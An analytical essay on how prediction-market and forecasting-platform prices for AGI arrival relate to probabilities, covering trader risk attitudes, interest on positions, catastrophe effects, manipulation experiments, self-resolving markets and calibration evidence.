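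Traders might also learn from the price. If a trader who thinks an event has a 5% chance sees a price of 15 cents, she may wonder what the others know and raise her estimate to 10%. Manski shows that this doesn't change the result as long as nobody's belief crosses the price, because everyone still bets on the same side as before.

### The log-utility reply

Few people bet their whole betting budget when a price is only one point away from their own estimate. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to an earlier draft of Manski's paper with a model of more cautious traders. These traders have log utility, meaning that their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their wealth. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much to them as going from $2,000 to $4,000, and losing everything is infinitely bad, so they never risk it all.

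A trader with wealth *y* chooses the number of Yes contracts, *x*, that maximises

q log(y + x(1 − p)) + (1 − q) log(y − xp).

The first term is her satisfaction if the event happens, weighted by her belief, and the second is her satisfaction if it doesn't. Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives

x = y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)).

If *x* is negative, she bets on No. A trader with $1,000 who thinks the probability is 20% when the price is 15 cents buys 392 contracts for about $59. One of Manski's traders would spend the whole $1,000.

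The size of each bet is proportional to the trader's wealth, *y*, and to the gap between her belief, *q*, and the price, *p*. In equilibrium purchases and sales cancel out, so the sum of *y*(*q* − *p*) over all traders is zero. The price is then the sum of *yq* divided by the sum of *y*, which is the average belief weighted by wealth. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the price is the average belief. For the group with beliefs centred on 10%, the price is exactly 10 cents here, compared with 14.6 cents under Manski's rule.

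Weighting beliefs by wealth can matter a lot in a small market. Suppose nine traders with $1,000 each put the chance of AGI by some date at 10%, and a tenth trader with $11,000 puts it at 60%. Their average belief is 15%, but the price is 37.5 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that this weighting could make prices more accurate if people with a record of good judgement become richer. That argument is weaker for AGI, because no trader can yet have made money by correctly predicting when it would arrive.

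Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other utility functions. When they spread traders' beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief. Traders less cautious than those with log utility pushed the price towards 50 cents, and more cautious traders pushed it away. The gap between the price and the average belief grew as traders disagreed more, and was largest near 0 and 1. Manski's traders, who are indifferent to risk, produced the largest errors in every case, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz call his example a worst case.

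In a free contest called Probability Football, about 1,320 players per game estimated each team's chance of winning. Wolfers and Zitzewitz compared these estimates with real-money prices on the same games and found that the prices were close to the average estimate. Where the two differed, the prices were further from 50 cents, the opposite of what Manski's model implies.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz probably describe most traders better than Manski does, but people disagree about AGI much more than about a football game. A better comparison may be a survey that Wolfers and Zitzewitz also used, in which American consumers estimated the chance that a stock fund would rise by at least 10% in a year. Their answers averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. When beliefs varied that much, the simulated price depended considerably on how cautious the traders were. In the final version of his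 paper, Manski accepts the log-utility result and concludes that prices generally depend on beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk together.

Neither model can be used to check whether the traders are right. Even a price that exactly matches their average belief can be far from the true probability if most of them have misjudged how fast AI is improving.

### The cost of locking up money

In both models, the bet pays out immediately. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) adds a delay to Manski's model. Suppose a risk-neutral trader thinks an event has a 5% chance, the contract settles in four years, and she can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere would grow to 1.04⁴, or about $1.17, so she bets only if she expects at least that much back for each dollar.

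A Yes contract is worth 5 cents to her on average at the end of the four years, so she buys it only if it costs less than 5/1.17, or about 4.3 cents. A No contract is worth 95 cents on average, so she pays at most 95/1.17, or about 81.2 cents, which corresponds to a Yes price of 18.8 cents. When Yes costs between 4.3 and 18.8 cents, a range called her no-trade band, neither contract is worth buying.

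The band is 14.5 cents wide, and her belief of 5% is close to its lower end. She would buy Yes if its price fell one cent below her estimate, but she wouldn't bet against it until the price rose nearly 14 cents above her estimate. The next table shows how the band changes with the trader's belief, the wait and the return available elsewhere.

| Belief | Years until settlement | Yearly return elsewhere | Buys Yes below | Buys No when Yes is above |
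|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 4% | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 5% | 4 | 4% | 4.3 cents | 18.8 cents |
| 5% | 10 | 4% | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |
| 5% | 4 | 10% | 3.4 cents | 35.1 cents |
| 50% | 4 | 4% | 42.7 cents | 57.3 cents |
| 95% | 4 | 4% | 81.2 cents | 95.7 cents |

The American stock market has returned about 10% a year on average over the past century, and some bettors measure their returns against it. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* ranked the wagers open on a site for long-term bets after subtracting what a stock index fund would earn in the meantime.

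The band is lopsided because the two sides of a bet cost different amounts. Antweiler (2012), in *Long-Term Prediction Markets*, calls this a money-at-risk asymmetry between long positions (bets on Yes) and short ones (bets on No). Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, illustrates it with a two-cent pricing error when the true chance is 20%. If Yes costs 18 cents, a buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, a return of 11.1%. If Yes costs 22 cents, a trader who bets on No expects to make 2 cents on 78, or about 2.5%. Money invested elsewhere at 4% a year would earn about 8% over two years, so only the first bet beats it. When the true chance is low, traders therefore correct a price that is too low much more readily than one that is too high. The reverse holds when the chance is high, because Yes then costs more than No, so the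 errors that remain tend to pull prices towards 50%.

How much the wait for settlement changes the price depends on how beliefs are distributed. Manski's rule gave a price of 14.6 cents for the group with beliefs between 0% and 20%, most of them near 10%. If the contract takes four years to settle and everyone can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the price rises to 16.3 cents. The effect on participation is much larger, because at that price only people who put the probability above 19.1% buy and only people who put it below 2.1% sell, so about 97% of the group don't trade. Maresca extended Antweiler's model to include a risky investment outside the market and found that a contract on an event with a 5% chance would cost about 11 cents two years ahead, although prices in Maresca's simulated markets moved far less.

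When a contract has a low price and a distant deadline, even someone certain that it will resolve No may not bet against it. A trader who is sure that AGI won't arrive within four years expects to receive a dollar for each No contract at the deadline. If she can earn 4% a year elsewhere, she won't pay more than 85.5 cents for it, so she won't bet against AGI unless Yes costs more than 14.5 cents. A price of 10 cents could therefore be far too high without giving sceptics a reason to trade.

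In June 2026, Kalshi's 71-cent contract had about three and a half years left. If traders could have earned 4% a year elsewhere, those who put the chance of an announcement between 67% and 82% would have had no reason to buy or sell. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which narrows this range because traders give up only the return they could earn above that interest.

A contract on AGI before 2030 can pay holders of Yes as soon as AGI is announced, but holders of No must wait until the deadline. The cost of waiting therefore discourages bets on No more than bets on Yes, which should push the price up a little further. Page and Clemen's model leaves out this asymmetry because it assumes that the outcome comes on one fixed date.

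Page and Clemen's model wrongly implies that, if savings accounts pay 5%, nobody would trade a contract with a year or more to run at more than about 95 cents or less than about 5 cents. They found that people did trade at such prices, and suggest that some enjoyed gambling while others wanted the price to send a message to the public or the press. People who care about the public debate on AI have an obvious reason to try to send a message through the price of an AGI contract, particularly if a few thousand dollars could move it.

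### Selling before the deadline

Page and Clemen admit that real traders can change their positions at any time. Four years of lost interest seemingly shouldn't matter to a trader who can buy No today and sell it next month.

Whether selling before the outcome improves the trader's return depends on what the next buyer will pay. Suppose the trader who believes the probability is 5% buys No at 81.2 cents, the most she would pay if she had to wait for the outcome. A year later she offers it to someone who also believes 5% and can also earn 4% a year. He has three years to wait, so he will pay at most 84.5 cents. At that price she makes 4%, the same as she could have made elsewhere. If she had paid 85 cents, she would have lost money.

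The second buyer can also plan to sell early, but then the price he will pay depends on what he expects a third buyer to pay, and so on until somebody holds the contract to the deadline. Each owner wants a return for the time they hold it, so selling early doesn't reduce the total return that buyers require for the wait.

The next buyer might be more patient and, if he can earn only 2% a year elsewhere, will pay up to 89.5 cents with three years left. But such buyers would have paid up to 87.8 cents a year earlier, so they would have outbid her from the start. The no-trade band is therefore narrower if some traders have poor alternatives and plenty of money. AGI contracts have attracted little money so far, so there is little sign of such traders. Page and Clemen argue that skilled traders are probably the least patient. Someone who expects to make 2% on each trade would earn a little over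 10% from five trades in a row, and would lose that income by leaving the money in a single long contract.

If other people adopt the trader's view and Yes falls from 15 cents to 8 over a year, No rises from 85 cents to 92, a return of 8.2%. But a new model that impresses people could easily raise the price of Yes instead. Trading costs also reduce returns. The 1.5-cent spread on Polymarket's OpenAI contract in June equaled more than five months' interest at 4% on a No contract bought for 85 cents.

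Being able to sell before the deadline makes long-term contracts attractive to people who expect news soon, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to correct a price that is likely to stay wrong until then.

### When nobody can collect

AGI could also affect what the winnings are worth. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, with AGI arriving before the contract's deadline in 40 of them. In 10 of those 40, AGI causes a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to collect. A trader choosing between Yes and No can ignore these 10 futures, since both bets are worthless there. Yes pays out in 30 of the remaining 90, so the price tends to 30/90, or about 33%, even if every trader believes the probability of AGI is 40%.

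The same reasoning raises the price of a contract on something that would *not* happen in a catastrophe. A post on the forum LessWrong, *prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, gives the example of an event with a 50% chance. It treats a third of the cases in which the event fails as if the trader got her money back. She then wins in half of all cases and loses her stake in only a third, so she should be willing to pay up to 60 cents. A contract on whether a company will still exist in 2035 could be overpriced for this reason.

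Treating a catastrophe as a refund makes sense if the money would have been just as useless outside the bet. But a trader who expects a catastrophe could instead spend the money while there is still time. A Yes contract pays her a dollar in 30 of 100 possible futures, so it is worth at most 30 cents to her. A No contract pays in 60 and is worth at most 60 cents, so she buys it only when Yes costs more than 40 cents. When Yes costs between 30 and 40 cents, she buys neither contract and spends her money. The risk of a catastrophe therefore has the same effect as a high interest rate, and creates a no-trade band even if the outcome is only days away.

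AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* (2024) concludes that markets may work less well for AI timelines than for other questions, because they can't reward correct predictions of an outcome that prevents the payout. The problem is smaller for contracts that resolve when AGI is announced. A start-up could call its chatbot AGI to attract investors without endangering anyone's winnings, and even if a dangerous system exists, some time could pass between the announcement and any disaster. The 33% figure assumes that the catastrophe comes before winners can use their money.

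Another post, *futarchy xrisks and near misses*, points out that many disasters classed as existential risks would be survivable or would take time to kill everyone, and that markets would probably collapse afterwards but might not. It mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to shelters, which would be valuable in the futures where cash might not be. The post argues that a bigger problem is people's irrationality about such risks, which markets can do little to correct. In ordinary markets, people who keep misjudging probabilities lose money and influence, but a trader who wrongly thinks that AI can't cause extinction would lose no money before the extinction happened.

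### When money is worth less, or more

Even if everyone survives, a dollar may be worth less after AGI. If AI makes most goods very cheap, or the trader expects to be much richer, an extra dollar will improve her life less than it would today. Suppose it is worth half as much to her. When she compares the two bets, the 40 futures with AGI then count as 20, while the 60 without AGI still count as 60, so the price tends to 20/80, or 25%.

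Both effects fit into one formula. If *q* is the probability of AGI, *s* is the share of AGI futures in which winners can collect, and *m* is the value of a dollar in those futures compared with a dollar in futures without AGI, then

price / (1 − price) = s × m × q / (1 − q).

The formula applies to risk-neutral traders who share the same beliefs and circumstances. With a 40% probability of AGI, it gives the following prices.

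| What happens if AGI arrives | s | m | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners can always collect, and money keeps its value | 1 | 1 | 40 cents |
| Nobody can collect in a quarter of cases | 0.75 | 1 | 33 cents |
| Money is worth half as much | 1 | 0.5 | 25 cents |
| Both of these | 0.75 | 0.5 | 20 cents |
| Money is worth twice as much | 1 | 2 | 57 cents |

The trader in the last row needs money more if AGI arrives. A translator who expects AI to take her job could hedge by buying Yes contracts as a kind of insurance. People pay more for home insurance than they expect to get back because the money comes when they need it most. For the same reason, she might pay 50 cents for a contract on an event she thinks has a 40% chance. If enough people hedged this way, the price would rise above the probability.

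Other hedgers would push the price down. An investor with most of her savings in AI companies does well if AGI arrives and badly if it doesn't, so she might buy No. The blog post *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets* compares this with the stock market. When people bet on a coin flip or a sports match, enough of them don't mind the risk to bring the price close to the probability. But few people would rather have extra money in good times than in bad, so shares, which pay off in good times, sell for less than their expected value. If most traders expect AGI to bring good times, Yes contracts should also sell for less than their expected value, which puts their price below the probability.

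Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote in *Prediction Markets* (2004) that most such markets involve some mix of sharing risk, having fun and passing on information. Their 2006 proof that prices equal average beliefs left out risk sharing by assuming that the event affects a trader's wealth only through the bet. That assumption is reasonable for a football game but much less so for AGI, which could change the value of a trader's job, savings and house.

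These effects are probably small in today's AGI contracts. Some of Kalshi's contracts had only a few thousand dollars of open interest in April, so nobody could have insured a salary with them. Someone who bets $20 for fun is unlikely to have worked out what a dollar will be worth after AGI. The effects would matter more if the contracts attracted large sums from professional investors, who do think about when they will need their winnings. More trading would make the price harder to move with a single order, but might not bring the price closer to the probability.

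Nobody can correct for these effects from the price alone. If nobody would be left to collect the payout in a quarter of AGI futures, a price of 71 cents corresponds to a probability of 77%. If AGI halves the value of money, the same price corresponds to 83%, and if hedgers value money twice as much after AGI, it corresponds to 55%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing what the traders expect AGI to do, which the exchanges don't ask them.

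### What is different on Metaculus

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so they give up no bank interest by forecasting on a question that closes in 2040. A forecaster who believes the probability is 5% can enter 5%. Rich people also get no extra weight, because each person has one forecast in the community prediction. Metaculus therefore avoids Manski's problem, the effect of wealth, and the no-trade band. Manifold avoids only some of these problems. Its play money can't earn bank interest, but a user who puts it into a market on AGI in 2040 can't bet it in a market that settles next week.

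The possibility of extinction can lower forecasts even when no money is at stake. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of AGI at 40%, expects that nobody will be scored in a quarter of those cases, and cares only about her score. To maximise her expected log score, 0.30 log(*r*) + 0.60 log(1 − *r*), she reports *r* = 0.30/0.90, or 33%, the same as the market price. Under any proper scoring rule, she does best by reporting the probability of AGI given that somebody will be around to score her. Forecasters who share her beliefs but simply report what they think will still answer 40%, and probably most do, since so little is at stake.

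A long delay, by contrast, reduces the value of every possible score. If a forecaster cares half as much about points she will receive in ten years as about points she receives today, a ten-year delay halves that value. Reporting her honest belief still gives her the best expected score, but she gains less by working out what she believes. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 40% and carelessly enters 35% worsens her expected score by only 0.0025. Few people would spend an evening reading about robotics to avoid such a small penalty years from now.

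Forecasters may care more about rewards they can get sooner than an accuracy score. A person known for expecting AGI soon might not want to enter a late date, and a newcomer might copy the community prediction to be taken more seriously. The score would eventually penalize both habits, but the forecaster may have left the site by then, and a question that never resolves is never scored.

Contests that reward only the highest-ranked players can also tempt those who are behind to take risks to catch up. Probability Football paid cash to its top three players. The organisers explained that honest estimates earned the most points on average, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that about 40% of players gave a probability of 0 or 1 in at least a tenth of their games. This was a mistake, because these players made up only 5% of the top 5% of finishers. In a simulation, the best strategy was to submit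 the market price adjusted by just one percentage point. Luck mostly evens out over a season of about 260 games, but an extreme forecast would be much more likely to win a contest with only three or four questions about AGI.

Slow scoring also deprives forecasters of practice. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but an AGI forecaster may have to wait decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

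Market forecasts can still be useful when a question takes years to settle. *Long-Term Forecasting with Prediction Markets* (Graefe and Weinhardt, 2008) compared two markets on long-term questions with a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts give estimates and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The markets and the panel produced similar results. This suggests that people can trade sensibly on such questions, but the markets and the experts could have made the same mistakes.

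## Experiments on market design and manipulation

In theory, a long wait for settlement distorts prices, but the predicted distortion depends on assumptions about the traders. Comparing real contracts with near and distant deadlines can't isolate the effect of the wait, because distant events are also harder to forecast. An experiment can give traders the same information and vary only the wait.

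### A four-day wait and a two-year wait

Maresca ran 400 simulated markets in which every trader was a copy of the language model GPT-5.2. Each market had ten traders with $10,000 apiece. Their instructions gave half a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one. The event they bet on had a true probability of 5% in half of the markets and 95% in the rest. The traders didn't know the true probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. At 5%, a typical trader would see about ten successes, give or take three.

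The traders then bought and sold Yes and No contracts through an order book for ten rounds. Afterwards they could put their leftover cash into a safe asset or a riskier one modelled on the stock market. In half of the markets the event was four days away, so these investments earned almost nothing. In the other half it was two years away, and over that time the safe asset paid 8% and the risky one averaged 20%. Maresca also varied whether traders earned interest on the value of their contracts at the safe rate. Each of the four combinations had 100 markets.

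Maresca knew the true probability and could therefore measure each market's error directly, as the difference between that probability and the last trade price.

| Average at the end of trading | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth held in contracts | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
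| Bid-ask spread, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Total volume | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |

The longer wait raised the average error by 0.72 percentage points without interest but only 0.12 points with it, so interest removed about 83% of the effect. Interest had a much larger effect on participation. Traders facing a two-year wait kept 17% of their wealth in contracts when there was no interest and 62% when there was.

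Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model predicted a bias of about 6 points. The bias in the simulated markets must have been smaller, because their average error from all causes was only 2.8 points. Page and Clemen's estimates from real trades, between 4.7 and 10.9 points, also exceed that error. Maresca suspects that much of the apparent mispricing in real long-term markets reflects genuine uncertainty about distant events.

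Even the 0.72-point estimate depends on which price is used. Maresca's main results use the last trade price, as Kalshi does. With the midpoint between the bid and the ask, which Polymarket uses, the longer wait raised the final error by 0.40 points, and neither this increase nor the effect of paying interest was statistically significant. The drop in participation is too large for the choice of price to matter.

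### How far the simulation carries over to AGI

Language models may trade too rationally to stand in for people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, each in markets made up of 20 copies of the same model, and compared them with 19 markets of human traders under the same conditions. The models kept prices close to the asset's value and produced much weaker bubbles than people did. Maresca replies that the cost of waiting works through rational decisions about where to put money, so rational traders should, if anything, show the effect more strongly.

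This reply covers only part of the problem. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a trader who believes the probability is 5% has no reason to trade over a two-year wait while Yes costs between 4.6 and 12.2 cents. A price of 12 cents could therefore persist, but nothing in the simulation pushed the price that high. One trader who saw 12 successes in 200 draws put the probability at 6.4%, offered to buy No at 88 and 90 cents, and offered 4 cents for Yes. When ten such traders start with an empty order book, the first prices form close to their estimates. In a real market, people who bet for fun or got excited about a new model could push the price up to 12 cents, and sceptics would have no reason to push it back because they would forgo interest while waiting.

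The simulated traders also agreed with each other far more than people do about AGI. Each had a sample from the true distribution, so their estimates typically differed by only a few points. Nobody can sample 200 futures and count how many contain AGI by 2030, so one trader can believe 10% and another 80% after reading the same news.

The two-year wait is also shorter than the wait for many AGI contracts. All trading took place before the wait began, so nobody could sell during it, and no news arrived. Errors grew over the ten rounds in all four versions, and grew most without interest, which suggests that they may be larger in contracts that trade for years. The 0.72-point figure is therefore probably too low for AGI contracts, but the experiment does not provide a way to estimate by how much.

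### Interest on Kalshi and Polymarket

In October 2024, Kalshi began paying 4.05% annual interest on cash and open positions "in any markets", which includes its AGI contracts. Maresca gives a rate of 3.25% for February 2026, and an undated Kalshi help page lists 3.50%, calculated each night from the last traded prices. According to the help page, Kalshi also requires an average balance of at least $250, so someone whose account holds only a $20 AGI position earns no interest.

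Polymarket followed in September 2025 by offering 4% a year on positions in "certain" markets. It pays this from its own funds and can change the rate at any time. According to blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* (2025), the first eligible markets were political and geopolitical, such as the 2028 US presidential election. CryptoRank likewise described the list as mostly elections and current events. Polymarket's contract on an OpenAI announcement probably wasn't on it, but this would cost traders little because the contract expires at the end of 2026.

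Interest matters most to people who bet against unlikely events. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, from Economist Writing Every Day, gives the example of presidential candidates with no chance of winning, whose contracts can trade at 4 or 5 cents early in a race. Betting against them becomes worthwhile if the exchange pays as much interest as a savings account.

For AGI contracts, the benefit of paying interest depends on what else a trader would do with the money. Suppose a trader thinks Yes has a 5% chance, faces a four-year wait and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Without interest, she bets on No only if Yes costs more than 18.8 cents. If Kalshi pays her 3.5% a year and she spends the interest on more of the same contracts, she bets on No once Yes costs more than 6.8 cents. But if she would otherwise hold shares that return 10% a year, interest lowers the Yes price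 above which she bets on No from 35.1 cents to only 25.5 cents.

Interest on a contract's market value is also less secure than interest at a bank. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents each, and the price falls to 25 cents. She now earns interest on $250 instead of the $500 she paid, and she can still lose the remaining $250.

When Maresca wrote, nobody could test these policies on real long-term contracts, because no contract longer than 18 months had both opened and settled since Kalshi started paying interest. Maresca thinks the extra participation may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, because it could make prices harder to manipulate.

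### Random bets on 817 markets

The effect of manipulation on a prediction market is hard to judge from past cases, because nobody knows what the price would have been without the manipulator. Economists long thought the effect wore off quickly, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz concluded in 2004 that manipulation attempts had little visible effect beyond a short transition.

In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups between December 2023 and April 2024. In one group they bought Yes until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in another they bought No until it fell by 5 points, and they left the third alone. Because the direction of each bet was random, the bets contained no information about the events, so any lasting price gap between the groups had to come from the bets themselves.

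The bets opened a gap of 10 points between the Yes and No groups. Other traders had narrowed it to 7.5 points after a week. The gap was 6.9 points after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so more than half of the manipulation's effect remained.

Some markets recovered faster than others:

| Type of market | Share of the shock undone after a week | Share undone in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Someone had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
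| The same question was on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the first of these differences is significant at the 5% level, and the last could easily be chance. Rasooly and Rozzi didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may have resisted manipulation for some other reason. But the pattern fits their model, in which a price recovers further when there are more traders, when they agree, and when they don't take the price as evidence. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ran evenly from 0% to 100%, a price pushed from 50% to 55% came back only about 40% of the way, because the traders were cautious and had limited money, so they didn't bet enough to undo the whole shock. When traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price didn't recover at all.

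During the first experiment, Manifold users could convert their mana into charitable donations but not cash. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore ran a second experiment between December 2024 and February 2025 on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They moved each price by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices seemed to recover somewhat faster than in the first experiment, but the Yes group stayed above the No group on each of the six days with full data, so markets with real money at stake could be manipulated too.

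### Manipulating an AGI price

Many of the 817 markets were about AI, but none was about AGI in 2030. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions that would settle after 2025 because very long-run markets are less typical of other platforms, though they acknowledged that such markets may be easier to manipulate. They also left out markets with fewer than ten traders, which would exclude the Manifold market on whether Metaculus' definition of AGI is too weak.

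The AGI contracts on the exchanges are larger than the markets in the experiment. The average Manifold market in the sample had 27 traders and total volume worth about $19, while Polymarket's OpenAI contract had 504 traders and about $78,000 in June 2026. The OpenAI contract traded on most days, and in the experiment, prices in markets with recent trades reversed half of the shock within a week. On these measures, AGI prices should recover faster than the average price in the experiment.

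Other features of AGI contracts suggest that they are easier to manipulate. Traders disagree widely, and many have little evidence beyond other people's opinions, so they may treat a higher price as new information. An outside forecast seemed to help the Manifold markets resist manipulation, but traders in contracts on when a company will announce AGI can't check a price jump against Metaculus in the same way. The Metaculus forecast is for when AI will meet criteria such as having a robot assemble a model Ferrari, which could happen at a different time from an announcement.

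If someone pushed an AGI contract from 15 cents to 20 and the price recovered at the average rate in the Manifold experiment, it would still be nearly 3 cents too high two months later. Anyone who quoted the price during that time would report a change in expectations that never happened. An enthusiast who made a large bet with no intent to mislead would have the same effect. Rasooly and Rozzi bet only once in each market, and they think a manipulator would do better with repeated bets of different sizes.

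More money in the market might not solve the problem, though Maresca hopes it would. It makes a price more expensive to move, which deters people with small budgets. But it also makes the move more expensive to undo, and other traders may take a costly bet more seriously. Rasooly and Rozzi's model therefore implies that a shock of a given size would last longer in a very large market. They haven't tested this, because few such markets exist and moving their prices would cost a lot.

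### Paying forecasters before the question settles

Interest compensates traders for waiting, but not if the question never settles or nobody is left to collect. Some researchers have tried to remove the wait by paying forecasters according to what other forecasters say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 such schemes.

The simplest scheme pays two people when their answers match. An early version was a computer game in which two players labelled the same picture. As Lehmann explains, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. The scheme rewards people for guessing the common answer and keeping special knowledge to themselves. If used for AGI timelines, it would encourage everyone to repeat the Metaculus median.

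Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a way to reward special knowledge. Their market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability once.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. The last report before the market closes becomes the reference, and the operator pays earlier forecasters for moving the forecast towards it.
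4. The last *k* forecasters receive a flat fee instead, because too few people came after them.

The payment adapts Hanson's logarithmic rule. If a forecaster changes the market's probability from *q′* to *q* and the reference turns out to be *r*, she receives

b × [r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′))].

Under Hanson's rule with *b* at $100, a trader who moved the price from 15% to 30% gained $69 if the event happened and lost $19 if it didn't. Here she gets an average of those two amounts, weighted by the last forecaster's probability. If the last forecaster reports 25%, she receives a quarter of the $69 minus three quarters of the $19, or $2.77. If the last forecaster returns to 15%, she loses $6.11. The operator can pay her as soon as the market closes, without knowing whether AGI ever arrives.

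A forecaster does best by reporting what she expects the last forecaster to say. The last forecaster will have seen her report and many others, and so will know more than she does. But she can't predict which way the extra information will move the forecast, so her best guess of the last report is her own current belief. She therefore does best by reporting that belief honestly.

The last forecaster also learns from her report, so she might exaggerate it to pull later forecasters along with her. Two forecasts that agree on 95% score better than two that agree on 60%. The *k* people with a flat fee are meant to prevent this, because if enough forecasters with fresh information come between her and the reference, their information outweighs her influence.

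### When honesty is the best strategy

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that all forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment, start from the same prior beliefs, and know all this about each other. Each forecaster must also have some private information that, given the true outcome, reveals nothing about anyone else's. This information must be at least slightly useful but not close to decisive.

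The number of forecasters needed in between depends on how good their information is. If each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, Srinivasan and colleagues' formula guarantees that 45 later forecasters will keep the gap between a person's own belief and the report she expects from the last forecaster below one percentage point. The same guarantee requires 149 forecasters if the hints are right 60% of the time, and 461 if they are right 55% of the time. Hints about the date of AGI are probably closer to 55% than to 70%. Metaculus has enough users on its main AGI questions to supply 461 forecasters, but the exchanges may not.

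Having many forecasters wouldn't be enough, because AGI forecasters violate two of the conditions. They don't start from the same beliefs, and most of their information comes from the same benchmarks, company announcements and essays. If a widely read essay is wrong, later forecasters are likely to repeat the mistake of earlier ones, and the market will pay both for agreeing. Even when all the conditions hold, the market only combines what people know now.

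The market also has equilibria in which nobody reveals any information. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, no one improves on it, so everyone who is scored earns zero. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this outcome less plausible because honest forecasters expect to earn more. But their model assumes that gathering information takes no effort, and a forecaster who would have to spend a week studying AI hardware might prefer to copy the previous forecast.

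Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test their market on people, but Lehmann describes a 2021 trial by Karger and colleagues of a related method, reciprocal scoring. The trial randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups for ten forecasting tasks. The first group had no reward for accuracy, the second was scored against the real outcomes, and the third earned more by predicting the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters", people with excellent track records. The third group was significantly more accurate than the first. But the participants may have treated the superforecasters as a close substitute for the truth, and the superforecasters' own scores depended on real outcomes. No such team exists for AGI, because nobody has a track record of predicting its arrival.

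Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these mechanisms is still too weak to recommend them. Most are hard to explain, and people who don't understand how their answers affect their pay have no particular reason to be honest.

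## How accurate settled markets have been

Nobody knows an event's true probability outside a simulation, so researchers check calibration by grouping many settled contracts that traded at about the same price and counting how many paid out. Trades made long before the outcome are the most relevant to AGI contracts, but there are few of them.

### Intrade, 2002–2007

Page and Clemen studied Intrade, a Dublin exchange that closed in 2013. After they dropped the markets with almost no trading, they had 1,787 markets and 512,612 transactions. Many markets depended on each other. For example, each candidate for a Senate seat might have a market, but only one could win. Page and Clemen therefore sorted the markets into 597 groups, which they treated as independent.

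They drew ten random transactions from each group so that a presidential election with tens of thousands of trades wouldn't dominate the results. For each price from 1 to 99 cents, they used the trades within ten cents of it to estimate how often contracts at that price paid out, giving the nearest trades the most weight. To see how much the results depended on chance, they repeated the calculation 400 times with resampled groups.

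Contracts at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4% of the time, so prices were too close to 50%. This bias was much stronger in politics, where the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. It was also stronger when a market had more than 100 days left, and prices shortly before the end were fairly well calibrated.

In theory, a trader could have exploited this bias. In the second half of the data, buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below 50 cents returned 9.55% on average. That profit disappears for a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year.

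### Missing information and bias

Because distant events are harder to forecast, early forecasts should be less accurate even if nothing distorts them. Suppose 50 of 100 events will happen. Two years out, nobody can tell which, and every price is 50 cents. Two days out, half the prices are 10 cents and half are 90, and the favored outcome happens 90% of the time. The average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.09, even though the prices are perfectly calibrated on both dates.

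A worse score at a long horizon is therefore not evidence of bias. Page and Clemen avoided this mistake by measuring calibration, but their result could have more than one cause. They attribute it to traders' dislike of locking up money. Traders with little information might also push prices towards 50% by starting from equal odds and adjusting too little. Page and Clemen concede that information could affect calibration, and their data can't separate the two explanations.

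If locked-up money were the only cause, the bias should vanish when the wait is short. Newer data from Kalshi suggest that it doesn't.

### Kalshi in the last ten days

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts on 12,403 events, from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. They took the last price before each market closed and, where they could, a price from each of the ten days before that. They left out hourly markets and contracts with less than $1,000 of trading.

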